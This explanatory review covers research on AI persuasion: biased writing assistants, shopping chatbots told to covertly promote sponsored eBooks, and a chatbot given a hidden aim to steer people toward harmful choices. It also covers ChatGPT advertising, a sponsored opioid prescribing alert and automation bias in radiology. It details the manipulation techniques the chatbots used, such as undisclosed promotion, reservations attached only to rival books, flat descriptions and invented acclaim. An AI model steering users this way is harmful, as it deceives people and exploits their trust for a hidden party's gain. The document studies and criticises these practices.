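Some participants in the second 2026 experiment read a warning before they wrote, and others read a debriefing right after. Neither measurably reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar messages have helped people resist misinformation. The experiment split 1,097 participants across four topics and several groups, so it could have missed a modest reduction, but it should have detected the effect of a warning that protected most people.

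Accounts of what the messages said differ. Naaman says in the Cornell release that the messages told people to be careful because the AI was going to be, or had been, biased. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* says the warning was about misinformation. *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, a post on the design blog Unsung, quotes the researchers comparing their messages to the brief, general notices in real products, such as ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes.

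A writer can't learn from a notice like that which side the suggestions favour or what they leave out. The notice also encourages people to look for errors, which is little help against selective framing. The writer who accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong" had, in a way, already checked them for accuracy and found no errors.

More specific warnings, which named the favoured candidate, worked better in the search experiments by Epstein and colleagues. The 2026 result is therefore evidence only against brief, general cautions before or after writing. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may need a warning beside the biased suggestions as they appear.

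But even a specific warning may not be enough. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 669 people in Britain write about political issues and then edit an AI-written version of their opinion. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up which said, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They edited the AI's text no more often than people who saw no warning, and were just as likely to prefer it to their own. The warnings described the kind of distortion to expect but didn't point to the sentences that contained it.

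According to Science News, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI. This precaution makes sense if the danger is that suggestions replace a writer's own ideas, but the 2026 experiments didn't test it. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, people always wrote their own paragraph first, and they still preferred the AI's version 63% of the time.

### Weeks later, with a weaker slant, in ordinary software

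Both teams measured opinions in the same session as the writing, so nobody knows whether the shifts lasted until the next day. The closest evidence comes from conversation rather than autocomplete. In a side test within a longer field experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. A chatbot slanted in favour of social media shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect of writing an essay might last longer, because the writer has committed to a position, or fade sooner, because the writer soon forgets the essay. Repeated use could strengthen the effect or teach people to ignore the suggestions.

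The experimental assistants were also much more one-sided than most real ones are likely to be. In 2023, judges found that 86% of the full sentences suggested by the model supported the side the researchers had chosen. A milder slant would presumably move people less, but it would also be harder to spot. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied something closer to this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They asked 50 specialists in analysing cause and effect to work through a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by a coin flip, and made the best honest case for it. The specialists took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half then rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The study measured what the specialists decided, though,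 and they may have gone along with the agent without being convinced.

Assistants that haven't been told to take a side also change what people appear to believe. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 people wrote about political issues with Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, and other people rated the results without knowing that AI was involved. When the writers had used AI, readers rated their opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and their confidence 7.8 points higher. The writers were free to edit the text but did so only 23% of the time, although most had said they didn't want AI to make them sound more extreme.

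In a follow-up study, instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help. The researchers had more success generating several drafts and choosing the one that a separate model predicted would be closest to the writer's position. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but writers preferred the AI's text less often, 49% of the time instead of 59%. A company competing for users would therefore have little commercial reason to adopt the method.

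Other research suggests that ordinary assistants don't always push people towards the extremes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports on a study in which AI tools that tidied up social media posts consistently tilted them towards one side of a debate, even when instructed to preserve the meaning. The direction of the shift may depend on the topic, the model and how much of the text the writer supplies.

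If people come to believe what they have written, these changes should eventually affect the writers' own opinions. Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers but didn't test whether the writers had changed their minds. To find out, researchers would have to record people's opinions, give some of them an ordinary assistant for their everyday writing, and ask everyone again weeks later.

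## A shopping chatbot that promotes sponsored products

In the writing experiments, the researchers decided which side the assistant would favour. Sellers have a reason to pay for a shopping chatbot to favour their products. An online shop usually shows paid placements as separate items in a list, and customers can learn to skip them. A chatbot can work the promotion into its advice, because the same model answers the customer's question and describes the products.

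In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how many people such promotion steers to sponsored products and how many notice it. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks, and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. Participants believed they would receive the book after the study.

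### One sponsored book in five

One group typed queries into an ordinary search page, while everyone else told a chatbot what they wanted to read. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models from early 2026, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2). For each request, it showed the five closest matches in a swipeable row. The software randomly picked one of those five books to be "sponsored", and two of the ten on each page of search results. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the rest on average, and people who ignored the promotion would have chosen one about 20% of the time.

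The search page ("search placement") and the plainest chatbot ("chat placement") listed sponsored books first, with their ordinary catalogue descriptions. For "chat persuasion", the researchers told the model to write its own descriptions and push readers strongly towards the sponsored book, without revealing that it was sponsored. "Labelled persuasion" kept the pushing but added a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. For "subtle persuasion", they told the model to steer readers without raising suspicion.

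Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked, from a list of every book recommended to them, the ones they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of these picks that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who reported no bias. The table gives each group's average score, the share of participants who reported bias, and the average score among those who did.

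| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Reported any bias | Accuracy among those who reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

Putting sponsored books first did little. People chose them 22.4% of the time on the search page, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and chat placement did not reliably beat the search page. The rate more than doubled when the models wrote persuasive descriptions, although the chatbot looked the same, so the wording accounted for nearly all of the effect. In Epstein and Robertson's search experiments, by contrast, order alone shifted votes, because it determined which articles people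 read about politicians they often barely knew. Order probably matters less to someone choosing among five novels, who can look at all five and has her own tastes.

About 11% of people reported bias even when every book kept its neutral description, and their picks of the favoured book were not much better than guesses. So perhaps half of the 22.3% who reported bias under chat persuasion would have reported it anyway. Most people didn't notice any bias, but those who noticed the persuasion usually knew which book it favoured.

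### What the label did, and what hiding cost

The label and the warning lowered the rate of sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the plausible range ran from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 4. This rules out the possibility that the label and warning undid most of the persuasion, but they may have helped a modest share of shoppers.

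The pattern also varied between models. The share of people who chose the sponsored book was 3 to 14 percentage points lower with a label for four of the five models, but 12 points higher for GPT-5.2. These differences may be noise, because each group had only about 80 people and the labelled groups took part two weeks after the unlabelled ones. They are still a reason not to conclude that labels have no effect.

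People who were shown a sponsorship label beside the book had a detection accuracy of only 35.1%. The question asked about bias rather than sponsorship, so someone who saw the label but thought the advice was fair would have answered no and scored zero. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people registered the label without connecting it to the way the chatbot was arguing.

Hiding the intent made the chatbots much less persuasive. Subtle persuasion led 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book, about 20 points fewer than chat persuasion. Compared with chat placement, chat persuasion led about 34 more of every 100 shoppers to choose a sponsored book and about 12 more to report bias. Subtle persuasion led about 14 more to choose a sponsored book and about 4 more to report bias, though the difference in reported bias could be due to chance. A company that feared complaints might well prefer the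 subtle version.

Neither version revealed the sponsorship, but the two differed in more than secrecy. The researchers told the models behind chat persuasion not to be afraid of being explicit. They told the models behind the subtle version to keep all the descriptions about the same length, which prevented them from using an effective technique.

### Underselling the other four books

Salvi and colleagues sorted the models' techniques into eleven kinds, six that made a book more attractive and five that made it less so. They had three other language models check every description for each technique, and counted a technique only when all three agreed. The results closely matched those of two human coders on a sample of 75 descriptions, although judgements of whether a description was flat were less consistent.

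Under chat persuasion, the models used superlatives such as "must-read" for nearly every sponsored book and almost never for the other books. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes more often than they did other books, by 65 percentage points. The researchers' coding guide gives the example "exactly the kind of slow-burn romance you described".

The models often attached a reservation to the other four books, as in the guide's example "Well-written, though some readers found the pacing slow". They did this 55 points more often for books without a sponsor than for the sponsored one. Such a sentence may well be true, since any popular novel has readers who found it slow. It becomes selective framing when the model mentions those readers for the rival books but not for the sponsored one.

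Other books received descriptions so flat that they gave no reason to read them, such as the accurate but bare "A collection of cosmic horror short stories." On average, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. Even the subtle chatbots wrote 29 more, despite the instruction to keep the lengths similar.

Reservations and flat descriptions were also the techniques most closely linked to readers choosing a sponsored book. Readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to do so when the model expressed reservations about every rival and none about the sponsored book than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 points for appeals to the reader's tastes. Superlatives showed no such link, but the analysis had few conversations without them for comparison.

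These links don't prove that the techniques caused the choices, because the models' replies varied with each reader. Someone with vague tastes might prompt more reservations from the model and also be easier to persuade. Still, the links suggest why so few people noticed. Readers are used to discounting a seller's praise, but mild criticism of a rival product sounds honest to them.

The models were 43 points more likely to credit a sponsored book with acclaim that the catalogue didn't support, such as a claim that critics consider it essential. Outright falsehoods, such as an inflated rating, were rare, at 3 points. In the labelled version, the models sometimes turned the disclosure into a selling point by suggesting that a book had earned its sponsorship through quality, which makes the label less useful.

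### A book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep their book or swap it for a $1 bonus. The books cost $7.40 on average, so anyone who took the dollar presumably had little interest in reading their book. Between 30% and 39% of people in each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. People the chatbots had persuaded were also about as confident as others that the book suited them.

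The researchers then explained the experiment, told participants which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, by 3 points under chat placement and by 1 on the search page, where the change could be due to chance. Most people had already taken the dollar, so a 5-point drop was a larger share of those who had kept their book. Under chat persuasion, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now gave it up, or about one in six, while 5 people switched from the dollar to the book.

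Salvi and colleagues attribute the drop to resentment at having been manipulated. The explanation may also have led participants to think they should feel that way. But the labelled group, which had known about the sponsorship all along, changed its mind just as much as the others. When people were told that the chatbot had been trying to sell them a book, they evidently learned something they had not learned from the label.

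The steering may not have harmed anyone. All five books were popular and matched the request, and people seemed to value the sponsored ones as much as the others. A bookseller who urges every customer to buy a favourite novel does something similar.

The equal keep rates are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Participants chose between the book and the dollar just after reading the sales pitch and before reading the book. If the pitch raised their hopes, they would have kept even a book that suited them less well. Nobody checked weeks later whether they had enjoyed the book, or whether they would have preferred one that the chatbot had dismissed in half a line.

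Even if readers lose nothing, the writers of the other books lose sales because of descriptions they will never see. The readers also asked for a comparison and received a skewed one. In Susser and colleagues' account, hidden steering like this is manipulation even if the book turns out to be good. The harm to each reader is slight, though, and two-thirds of the participants cared so little about their book that they preferred a dollar.

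The effect could be larger or smaller in real shopping. Shoppers can read reviews elsewhere, which the researchers asked participants not to do, and people think harder when they are spending their own money. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, whereas real advertisers could target the people most likely to want their products. The products whose sellers pay the most for promotion may also be more harmful than a well-liked novel.

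### Hidden aims and worse choices

An earlier experiment tested whether a chatbot could steer people towards options that really were bad. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o about three imaginary situations. For some participants these were purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine. For others they were emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work.

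Each situation came with four options, one good and three bad. The bad purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that went over budget, and one with a low initial price but a subscription that eventually cost more. The bad responses to the emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the chatbot for at least ten turns.

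A neutral chatbot tried to help. A manipulative one had a hidden target among the bad options and was instructed to award itself 100 points for reaching it, 50 for another bad option and none for the good one. A third had the same target plus a list of tactics from psychology, such as charm, guilt and urgency.

In the emotional situations, 42.3% of people who used the manipulative chatbot moved to a harmful option, compared with 12.8% of those who used the neutral one. For purchases, the paper reports 61.4% against 28.3% in its results, but 62.3% against 35.8% in its abstract. These counts include people who moved from one bad option to another, which is partly why the neutral chatbot's figures for purchases are so high. The contrast is clearer in shifts towards the good option, which made up 31.7% of purchase decisions with the neutral chatbot and 5.3% with the manipulative one.

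The list of tactics barely changed how many people moved to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough for manipulation, without special expertise. This goes a little far, because even the simpler manipulative chatbot had each participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the associated weaknesses.

The tactics may have made the steering easier to spot. In open comments about the purchases, 28.9% of people whose chatbot had the list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the simpler manipulative chatbot and nobody for the neutral one. In the emotional situations, fewer than 10% mentioned such signs with either manipulative chatbot. Sabour and colleagues never asked directly about hidden motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't write down. Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful,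 which the team also takes as a sign that they were unaware of the manipulation, but a customer can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he works on commission.

Participants in this experiment judged a hypothetical situation involving unnamed products. The options were harmful but imaginary, and participants risked no money or friendships. They may have deferred to the chatbot because a mistake had no consequences. In the other experiment, people believed their choice was real, but no option could hurt them. Neither experiment shows how many people a chatbot could persuade to make a harmful purchase with their own money.

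### Advertising in ChatGPT

Chatbots now carry advertising on a large scale. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), tens of thousands of advertisers were using the system, which was generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

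These ads differ from the promotion that Salvi and colleagues tested. They began as a box at the bottom of the chat with a short message, a picture and a link. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, compared them to old web banners. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, are labelled and stay visually separate. If OpenAI keeps that promise, the ads are closer to chat placement, which had little effect, than to chat persuasion. The company also reported in March that people rarely dismissed the ads and that its measures of trust had not changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who don't recognise an ad have no reason to dismiss it.

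OpenAI chooses ads using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model infers what the user wants from several messages and runs the auction between advertisers. Someone who mentions a bad back in one message and a small flat in the next could then see an ad for a compact office chair without asking for one.

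The format and rules of ChatGPT's ads have changed quickly. In June, the label changed from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved from the top left of the box to the right, as pictures in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) show. At launch, OpenAI kept ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* by Southern (2026), who counts four changes to the rules since March. In October, the company confirmed that it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is working on a reply (Schoon, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, 2026).

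Advertising is also becoming conversational. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", business-sponsored chatbots that users can ask about a product after clicking on an ad. According to the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), these conversations are clearly labelled as advertising and kept separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier chat. The report adds that OpenAI is introducing a feature that adapts an ad's wording to the conversation. In the eBook experiment, appeals to the reader's own tastes were among the techniques most closely linked to success.

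A Sponsored Agent most resembles that experiment's labelled persuasion version, in which more than half of the participants still chose the sponsored book. But those participants were using what looked like a general shopping assistant, while someone who clicks on a shoe company's ad knows whose chatbot it is and can expect it to favour that company's shoes. That person may still not notice how it describes the alternatives.

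Steering inside ordinary answers would be much harder to recognise. Salvi and colleagues note that Google has had ads in its AI search summaries since 2024, and that Amazon and Walmart run shopping assistants. A retailer earns more from some products than from others. A customer who reads one answer from its assistant cannot tell whether a lukewarm description reflects the product or the retailer's profit margin, and an auditor would have to compare many conversations to find out.

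## Prescribing alerts designed with an opioid maker

Unlike the promotion in the eBook experiment, which nobody had really paid for, this case involved a drug company that paid to influence software used by American doctors. The company was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin and other extended-release opioids, which are strong, addictive painkillers that release the drug slowly. The software was a free electronic health record from Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, and doctors used it to keep patients' notes and write prescriptions. The criminal case that followed shows how the influence was planned.

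Practice Fusion sold alerts to drug companies. Alerts are a form of clinical decision support, software that shows doctors reminders, options or recommendations while they treat a patient. In March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, mostly for an alert about pain. The alert ran from that July until spring 2019. In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations.

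The alert followed fixed rules that people had written. For example, it appeared when a patient had twice reported a certain level of pain. The case is still relevant to AI because doctors, much like people reading a chatbot's answer, received a recommendation from a tool they relied on and couldn't see who had shaped it. A learning system could favour a sponsor in the same way without containing any written rule that an investigator could read.

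### A sales plan for falling doses

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in 2013. They first considered a tool to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had a history of substance abuse, but didn't pursue it. By March 2015, Purdue had told Practice Fusion that the average dose of its leading opioid was falling because doctors were wary of high doses. Practice Fusion's sales slides proposed targeting patients who had never been prescribed opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but earned Purdue less.

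Practice Fusion estimated that Purdue would earn between 5.8 and 7.8 times what it spent. An employee told colleagues to leave this estimate out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue in person. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of any Purdue product.

### Who saw the alert, and what it left out

The finished product had three alerts. The first encouraged doctors to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was now, on average, at its worst and at its least. It appeared if a patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third told the doctor to make a treatment plan. It appeared if the patient had reported a score of 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

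These prompts are a form of framing because they kept the doctor's attention on how much pain the patient felt. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which set out the criminal charges, cites a memo in which a Purdue physician listed "concerns", including that the questionnaire could increase extended-release opioid use. The rules also covered people who had no lasting pain. For example, someone with a sprained ankle in May and a sore back in July could qualify.

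The alert omitted part of the federal quality measure cited in the contract. The measure called for doctors to document a plan whenever an assessment found pain, but the alert prompted them for one only if the pain was chronic or had passed the threshold. This left out patients with milder pain, who were less likely to need a strong drug.

Two weeks after the contract took effect, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published new advice on opioids for chronic pain. It told doctors to prefer other treatments, to start with immediate-release drugs if they prescribed opioids, and to reserve extended-release ones for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken opioids daily for at least a week. Employees of both companies read this advice while designing the alert but did not include it.

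The companies took most of the treatment options from a *New England Journal of Medicine* article about opioid abuse, although the article cautioned that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain. Purdue asked for opioids to be added to the article's treatments. The companies left out the article's risk factors for overdose and addiction, which included extended-release drugs, and its safeguards, such as screening patients for addiction. This was probably the most serious omission, because the information was a reason not to prescribe Purdue's product.

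The doctor then chose from a drop-down menu of ten options in alphabetical order, including biofeedback, physical therapy, ordinary painkillers such as acetaminophen, referral to a specialist and surgery. Opioids came seventh, so their position didn't give them the advantage a top search result has. But the menu framed them as equal to the other options, even though Purdue's leading opioid was labeled only for patients whose pain other treatments could not adequately control.

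The court papers don't describe any option as preselected, so the menu itself wasn't a default. The closest thing to a default was the alert's presence in the software, because Practice Fusion's updates reached doctors automatically (Li and Zhou, 2025, *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*).

The menu's wording combined framing with omission by listing "Opioid Therapy (Short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" without naming a brand or sponsor. A Purdue marketing director had asked for extended-release opioids to appear in the alert, and a Practice Fusion sales director who was not a physician added them to the draft. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain, approved the change. Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it would probably get most of any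 growth in that market even without its brand name on the menu.

### From 230 million alerts to extra prescriptions

Practice Fusion admitted that the alert appeared about 230 million times, and that doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. It also admitted telling Purdue at a meeting in December 2016 that there had been "a general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alert began. Its data showed that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. These patients may have been harder to treat, so the figure doesn't show that the drugs were less effective. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the alert, but it continued for more than two years.

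The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the alert led to tens of thousands of extra prescriptions. Practice Fusion's admissions don't include this number. Prosecutors based it on the higher prescribing rate among doctors who received the alert, which is weak evidence that the alert caused the difference. Pain triggered the alert, so doctors with many patients in pain would have seen it more often and prescribed more opioids anyway.

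Prosecutors also described a poster that the two companies presented at a public symposium. It reported that the share of treatment plans listing opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%, which made the alert seem to have encouraged more cautious prescribing. But the alert had also led doctors to record thousands more plans each month, so a smaller share didn't necessarily mean fewer prescriptions. The poster included no analysis of prescriptions for extended-release opioids and didn't mention that the alert was meant to increase them.

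Li and Zhou provide stronger evidence on the alert's effect. They used records from 2013 to 2021 from Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. They compared 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert existed with nearby doctors in the same specialties who used other vendors' software. Long-acting opioids include Purdue's extended-release products. Both groups prescribed fewer of these opioids over time, but the Practice Fusion group cut back less.

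| Average long-acting opioid claims per doctor per year | 2013–2015, before the alert | 2016–2018, alert active | 2019–2021, mostly after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion doctors | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Comparison doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

After adjusting for differences between patients and areas, Li and Zhou estimate that the alert led Practice Fusion doctors to make 5.9% more long-acting opioid claims while it was active. That is about 0.8 extra claims per doctor per year, or roughly 13,000 in total over three years. The study covers only some of Practice Fusion's users and only their Medicare patients, so the prosecutors' figure of tens of thousands is plausible. Claims for short-acting opioids did not rise, which suggests that the doctors had not become more willing to prescribe opioids in general.

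The estimate rose to 11.6% in 2019–2021, after the alert was gone. Li and Zhou found that the number of patients receiving the drugs had grown but the amount per patient had not, which makes patients' dependence on the drugs a less likely explanation. The effect was about as large among doctors who had moved to another city and presumably had new patients, though that estimate is much less precise. Doctors may therefore have kept prescribing out of habit after the alert was removed, much as people in Vicente and Matute's experiment kept making a biased AI's errors after they stopped using it.

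These results depend on the assumption that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the alert. Li and Zhou had only three earlier years of data to check this. Their finding holds if the assumption is moderately wrong, but it is no longer significant at the usual level if the trends would have diverged by as much as the largest year-to-year divergence before the alert. They also knew which doctors had adopted the software, but not which of them saw the alert. And they couldn't separate Purdue's influence on the design from the effect of reminding doctors about pain at all. An alert designed without a sponsor might also have increased prescribing, although there is little reason to expect that one following the CDC's advice would have increased prescribing of long-acting opioids in particular.

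### Why doctors could not see it

In any one consultation, the alert looked like ordinary medical software. A real quality measure called for pain assessments, every treatment on the menu was real, and the doctor was free to choose another one. The companies presented the alert "as objective medical guidance", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations* (2021). A doctor who knew the CDC's advice might have noticed that it was missing, but could have blamed carelessness or a slow update.

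Doctors would also have had trouble noticing a change in their own prescribing, because an extra 0.8 claims a year is far too few to stand out, especially when a doctor's total is falling. If the alert caused tens of thousands of prescriptions, it caused roughly one for every 2,000 to 12,000 times it appeared, so it almost never changed whether a doctor prescribed an extended-release opioid. Practice Fusion could have seen the pattern much more easily, because it had prescribing data from tens of thousands of doctors.

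Switching software wouldn't have been an easy way to avoid the alerts either. Li and Zhou found that only about 0.3% of doctors changed vendors in a given year.

Investigators reconstructed the scheme from the companies' emails, slides and contract. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), Practice Fusion did not disclose the scheme even after prosecutors demanded documents about Purdue, and it told them several times that it had found nothing troubling. In November 2018, prosecutors informed the company that they didn't consider it cooperative, and they then carried out part of the investigation covertly. Practice Fusion began to cooperate and removed every alert that a drug company had paid for only after prosecutors said in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges. Steven Mack, the company's former director of national accounts, later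 admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from his laptop.

Under the agreement, prosecutors would drop the charges after three years if Practice Fusion kept to its terms, which included publishing the documents behind the case. About $26 million of the $145 million was a criminal penalty. The rest settled civil claims, which also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and an accusation that Practice Fusion had obtained federal certification for its software by deception. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), the civil claims are still allegations except where they overlap with what the company admitted. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the pain alert did.

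Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020. Its chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase sales of extended-release opioids, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies* reports.

### Ten tablets instead of thirty

Prescribing software can also influence doctors through defaults. When a doctor orders an opioid, many systems fill in the number of tablets, and hospitals have lowered this number so that patients have fewer leftover pills that they or their relatives might misuse.

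Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, tested a lower default quantity for opioid prescriptions at 32 primary care clinics and four emergency departments in the Bronx, New York. They randomly assigned half of the sites to a default of 10 tablets for new prescriptions of common short-acting opioids. The other sites kept their existing settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank field. The trial covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients, and followed the sites for 18 months after the change.

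The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1% at the sites with the new default. It also rose at the other sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%, because doctors were already becoming more cautious. After adjusting for differences between the sites and their patients, Bachhuber and colleagues attribute a rise of 7.6 percentage points to the default, along with an average reduction of 2.1 tablets per prescription. Without the comparison sites, they would have attributed a rise about twice as large to the default. The effect had not faded by the end of the trial.

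A default that is too low could leave patients in pain. Overall, patients at the sites with the new default were not significantly more likely to get another opioid prescription within 30 days, visit an emergency department or be hospitalized. However, the default's effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 percentage points higher for patients prescribed the more tightly controlled opioids than for other patients, and its effect on emergency visits was 1.7 points higher. This exploratory analysis needs confirmation, but it suggests that the same default number may not suit every opioid.

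Bachhuber and colleagues cite ten earlier studies in which a new or lower default, sometimes combined with other measures, was associated with smaller opioid prescriptions. Two studies that removed the default had mixed results. More recently, *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* found that the average prescription for one common opioid shrank by 15% when an emergency department removed a default of 20 tablets and made prescribers enter a number. Surgical residents, however, did not significantly change how much they prescribed. The old default had apparently led some prescribers to order larger quantities, and it could have done so even if it had no sponsor and nobody intended that effect.

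A doctor may not realise how much a default of 10 tablets affects the number she prescribes, but she can see the number and change it. Hospitals can also tell staff about the defaults they set, as the San Francisco emergency department studied in *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (Johnson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) did when it lowered its own. Purdue and Practice Fusion could hardly have told doctors that the pain alert was meant to sell more extended-release opioids.

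## Doctors given wrong advice by AI

Doctors who used Practice Fusion's software had little chance of noticing the slant in its pain alert. Medical professionals in several experiments had a much better chance of noticing when an AI system's advice was wrong, because researchers also gave them the scan or case history they needed to check it.

These experiments help show how far a trusted source can sway someone with years of training. The errors were mistakes rather than manipulation, and no company stood to gain from them, but a doctor can't tell from the advice itself whether it is wrong by accident or because a sponsor paid for it. The cases also have right answers, which makes the effect easier to measure than a change of opinion about fracking.

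Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

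In one of the best-known experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

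| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, who were also more easily led into choosing too high a category. But the very experienced group had only five members, and they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. They averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

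The gap between the columns overstates the harm, because the AI's correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so we don't know how the radiologists would have done alone. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

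A system can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers typically found 71% without the AI but only 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that an area was safe.

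Some evidence suggests that computer assistance can harm the performance of the most skilled mammogram readers the most. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that skill protects against wrong advice.

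Doctors also defer to human experts in this way. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by about the same amount whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI. The main difference may be scale, since one flawed AI system can give the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors.

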